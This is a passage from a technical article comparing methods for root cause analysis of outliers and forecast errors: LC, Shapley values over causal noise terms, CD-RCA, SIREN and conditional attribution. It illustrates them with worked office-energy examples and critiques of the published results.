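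On the other hand, the inputs with high scores had nothing wrong with them, and people had to identify the holiday as the explanation. A strike, or a fault that shut down most of the equipment for the day, could also make a Thursday resemble a Saturday and so produce similar scores. The holiday on the Indian calendar made an equipment fault unlikely. An automated system that "repaired" the highest-scoring input would have corrupted a correct record.

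LC's output was a good comparison with other days, but the inputs it named were not responsible for the gap, since changing them would have repaired nothing. The name "responsibility score" encourages users to misread the output. "Most similar normal case" would describe what LC finds more accurately.

### Dividing the blame among noise terms

A statement about causes needs information that a prediction model doesn't contain. Budhathoki and colleagues start from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

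Xⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of Xⱼ, Nⱼ)

The noise term Nⱼ stands for whatever affects Xⱼ beyond its listed causes. The method assumes that the noise terms are independent of each other and that the user can recover them from the data. If the noise is simply added, it is the variable's value minus the value its causes predict. The calculation has four steps:

1. Recover every noise term for the case in question.
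2. Compute the target's outlier score, −ln P, where P is the probability of a value at least as extreme.
3. Replace some of the noise terms with random draws from their normal distributions, and compute how likely the target is to remain as extreme.
4. Average the effect of replacing each term over all orders of replacement, which gives its Shapley value.

A variable gets a high score if the target would probably have been less extreme had that variable responded to its causes in the usual way. The scores add up to the outlier score, and the target's own noise term can account for most of it. In Budhathoki and colleagues' example of a hypothetical online shop, the web service responds extremely slowly to one customer. The web service itself accounts for 58% of the outlier score and the database behind it for 40%.

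#### No input may be responsible

Suppose the forecasting model is correct, its inputs are the direct causes of consumption, and all readings are accurate. Then y = f(x) + N, and the deviation is

f(x) − y = −N

The whole gap comes from consumption's own noise, so every input's score is zero. Any method that must divide the gap among the inputs will give a wrong answer, no matter how it uses the observed value.

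*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, introduces a "conditional outlier score", which measures how unexpected a value is given its direct causes. The anomaly score −ln p(y | x) measures much the same thing when the inputs are the causes. A high score therefore already suggests that something other than the inputs is responsible for the gap, unless a reading or the model is wrong.

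The method of Budhathoki and colleagues explains unusual values, not prediction errors. A reading of 7 in the running example is well above average, so the method would attribute it to the heat even though the prediction was perfect. To explain the gap, the user has to make the gap itself the target.

#### Three faults with the same deviation

"None of the inputs" may be correct, but it doesn't help the building's owner much. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the graph contains the root causes, and they tell users to add variables if it does not. Suppose the model predicts 7 and the meter reads 4, so the deviation is +3. The owner adds two variables that the forecast doesn't use, the number of people in the building and the load of its equipment, including the air conditioning. With each expressed as a departure from its normal level, in units of consumption, the equations are:

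- attendance = N₁
- equipment load = attendance + N₂
- meter reading − 7 = equipment load + N₃

Each noise term is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ⅓, so the readings scatter around the prediction with variance 1. Three different faults lead to the same reading:

| What went wrong | Attendance | Equipment load | Reading minus 7 | Noise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stayed at home | −3 | −3 | −3 | (−3, 0, 0) |
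| The air conditioning failed | 0 | −3 | −3 | (0, −3, 0) |
| The meter under-reported | 0 | 0 | −3 | (0, 0, −3) |

The forecast's inputs, temperature and humidity, are the same in all three rows, so LC returns (−0.9, −0.3) each time.

For the causal method, count any reading of 4 or less as an equally extreme event. When staff stayed at home, its probability depends on which noise terms the method replaces with random draws:

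- no terms: 1
- N₂, N₃ or both: ½
- N₁ alone: 0.0000001
- N₁ and one other: 0.00012
- all three: 0.00135

The outlier score is −ln 0.00135, or about 6.61. Averaging each variable's contribution over the six orders gives 10.12 for attendance and −1.76 for each of the other two. Those two are negative because their noise terms were at their average of 0, and such a low reading is less likely with those values than with random ones.

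All three noise terms enter the sum in the same way, so the other rows have the same scores, assigned to different terms. The equipment gets 10.12 when the air conditioning fails. When the meter under-reports, the reading's own noise gets the 10.12, so the owner knows to look for a cause outside attendance and equipment.

The result depends on which variables the graph includes. If it omits attendance, the method can't distinguish an empty building from a failed air conditioner, and it attributes the gap to the equipment in both cases. In the Indian office, where the only inputs were the weather and the weekday, it would have attributed the whole gap to consumption itself. That is more accurate than LC's attribution to the weekend indicators, but it would have given the managers less information.

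#### A high sensitivity need not mean a high score

One might expect a noise term to get more blame if the target is more sensitive to it. Budhathoki and colleagues warn against this with a model of two variables. Let y = 3x + N, where x and N both have mean 0 and variance 1, and let both equal 2. The reading is 8, of which x accounts for 6. Yet the two scores are equal, at 2.58 each, because a random replacement for either one must be at least 2 to keep the reading at 8 or more. (A slip in the published derivation makes the scores appear to differ.)

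The equality depends on how one defines the event. If a reading of 7 counts as the same outlier, x gets 2.76 and N gets 1.56. Budhathoki and colleagues discuss such a tolerance but leave it out because the user would have to choose another setting. They expect the oddity to fade as the number of variables grows.

### Tests of the causal approach

Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations and planted between one and five unusual noise values in each test case. Their method ranked the planted causes better than Z-scores did. Its advantage shrank when they deleted edges from the graph, but it still did no worse than Z-scores with 40% of the edges missing. They caution against generalising from this, since the equations could be wrong in many other ways.

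They also applied the method to four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a measuring station in England, just downstream of where three rivers meet. The method attributed nearly all of the extreme flow to the rivers upstream. This is sensible, but the graph has no rainfall measurements, so rain could not receive a score, just as the holiday could not in the office building example.

*Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (CD-RCA) applies the same Shapley values to prediction errors. It estimates a causal graph of the inputs, the observed value and the error from past data, so the user does not have to supply one. In the main test, a large disturbance to one input, X₁, also affected another input, X₂, and the observed value. CD-RCA identified X₁ as the root cause. LIME, averaged integrated gradients, LC, GPA and the Z-score almost never did, and most of them chose X₂.

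That is a fair test of whether LC can find origins, but the result doesn't show that LC malfunctioned. X₂ had an unusual value, and X₂ alone was enough to predict the target. LC searches for a change in the model's inputs that would fit the observation, and it uses no information about why X₂ was unusual.

CD-RCA's accuracy stayed at about 66% for weak disturbances and 99% for strong ones when the researchers added one, two or three false edges to the graph. This is a mild test, because a regression can give an extra edge almost no weight but can't make up for a missing one.

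The researchers also studied forecasts of the water flowing into the Taisetsu Dam in Japan. For the five largest errors, CD-RCA gave its highest scores to soil water at two upstream stations, while LC's top three were all elsewhere. The Z-score, which uses neither a model nor a graph, pointed to the same two stations as CD-RCA. Nobody knows the true causes, so this case can't show that the causal calculation improved on the Z-score.

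### SIREN

Shapley values over noise terms are slow to compute for large graphs, and they require a stored sample of normal noise. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that avoids both problems. The "score" in the title is the score function, the slope of the log-density, which shows how quickly a value becomes more or less probable as it changes.

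For each variable, SIREN trains one small neural network to estimate the score function of the variable's noise and another to predict the variable from its causes. To explain an outlier, it gradually moves the noise terms from their observed values towards normal ones, using the random process by which diffusion models generate data. It adds up the gradients along this path, as integrated gradients does, and uses the chain rule to carry each noise term's effect through the graph to the target. It needs the original data only for training.

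Nguyen and colleagues tested SIREN on random graphs, on delays in an online shop's cloud services and on delays in a supply chain. The table gives a ranking score that reaches 100 when the true causes come first. The score is averaged over several ranking lengths in the first two tests and covers only the top place in the third.

| Method | Random graphs | Cloud services | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
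| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Shapley values over noise terms | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Size of each noise term | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Z-score | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

SIREN has a clear lead on the random graphs and in the supply chain, but Shapley values match it on the cloud services. Nguyen and colleagues describe the supply-chain and cloud datasets as real-world, although they simulated the delays and introduced the faults. SIREN also had the correct graph in the cloud test, so we can infer little from the results about how well it would work for a user who has to guess the graph.

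Nguyen and colleagues claim that the scores add up to the change in the outlier measure, but their definition multiplies each score by half the distance its noise term has moved. This factor differs between variables, but the proof treats it as a constant and drops it. Suppose the target is the sum of two standard normal noise terms with values 3 and 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. On a straight path, the outlier measure rises by 4, and integrated gradients divides this into 3 and 1. With the extra factor, the scores become 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5 instead of 4 and exaggerate the larger share.

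SIREN assumes a known graph without loops, independent noise terms and no hidden common causes. It explains an unusual value of the target, so a user who wants to explain a forecast error has to add the deviation to the graph.

### Comparing an anomaly with similar normal states

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* presents a method for the many users who have plenty of normal data but no causal graph. The method scores a sensor by how far the anomaly score falls when normal readings replace the sensor's own. These readings come from the three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved most like they do now. To make the search for these periods reliable with many sensors, the method compares compressed versions of the data, produced by a neural network or by UMAP, a standard technique for reducing the number of dimensions.

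The main test used a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, where the researchers knew which components each attack had targeted. On average, the neural-network version placed 54% of the targeted components among its top three. The best competing method, which uses Shapley values adapted to time series, reached 39%, and Kernel SHAP reached 6%. Results varied widely between attacks, and in 14 of the 36 with published results, none of the targeted components made the top three. Accuracy also varied with the time window, from 59% with windows of 5 time steps to 29% with windows of 200.

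For a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, process engineers confirmed that the method had found the correct group of sensors in "nearly all evaluated anomalies". The paper doesn't give the number of anomalies or compare these verdicts with the engineers' verdicts on other methods.

The three faults in the office show what the method loses without a graph. Let the anomaly score be the negative log-likelihood of attendance, equipment load and meter reading together, and let the replacement values come from their exact conditional distributions. The scores are then:

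| What went wrong | Attendance | Equipment load | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stayed at home | 6.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The air conditioning failed | 6.25 | 6.25 | −0.5 |
| The meter under-reported | −0.5 | 6.25 | 13 |

The method ranks the right variable first when staff stay at home and when the meter fails. When the air conditioning fails, attendance ties with the equipment, even though attendance was normal. Lower attendance would have made the low load less surprising, and without the direction of the causal arrow the method can't rule out attendance as the cause.

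The comparison also needs normal periods in which the rest of the system was in a similar state. When a fault spreads to many sensors, there are few such periods, and the closest ones may be poor substitutes.

### How much causal knowledge is realistic

Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), a group that includes two of the researchers behind the noise-term method, criticise that method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*. They object to its computing time and to its need for the exact equations as well as the graph. They also argue that even experimental data can't determine those equations.

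For example, let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let N be standard normal noise. The equations y = N and y = A · N produce the same distribution of data, and even setting A by hand would not distinguish them. If A is −1 and y is −3, A's score is 0 under the first equation and 0.35 under the second, again counting only readings at least as low. Assuming that noise is always added rather than multiplied rules out the second equation, but that assumption has to come from knowledge of the system.

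They also object that the method relies on regressions where there is little or no data. The records may include no other working day when the office was almost empty, so the expected equipment load is an extrapolation. If some machines never switch off, a straight line will predict too low a load, and the equipment will appear to have used too much power even though it ran as usual.

Okati and colleagues propose simpler methods for finding a single root cause. One needs only the graph, and another picks the variable with the highest anomaly score, because a weak anomaly is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. In the office example, picking the highest score works for all three faults. When staff stay at home, attendance is 5.2 standard deviations below normal, the equipment load 3.7 and the reading 3, since each step adds noise that makes the same shift less unusual. The rule isn't reliable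 in general, because the Z-score, which follows the same idea, almost never found X₁ in the CD-RCA test.

Loops are another difficulty, and they are common in buildings. A warm room makes the thermostat start the air conditioning, which cools the room. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that it is still possible to produce a shortlist of possible root causes without knowing the graph, provided that the equations are linear and the disturbance is strong. The list contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that lie on a loop with them.

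Even a complete and correct graph doesn't solve the problem of faulty sensors. If the temperature and humidity readings contain errors e₁ and e₂, the deviation in the running example is

f(x) − y = 3e₁ + e₂ − N

The user knows only the left-hand side, so they can't recover the three terms on the right or begin the noise-term method. A second thermometer next to the first would help more than another attribution method, because a difference between their readings would be direct evidence that at least one is wrong.
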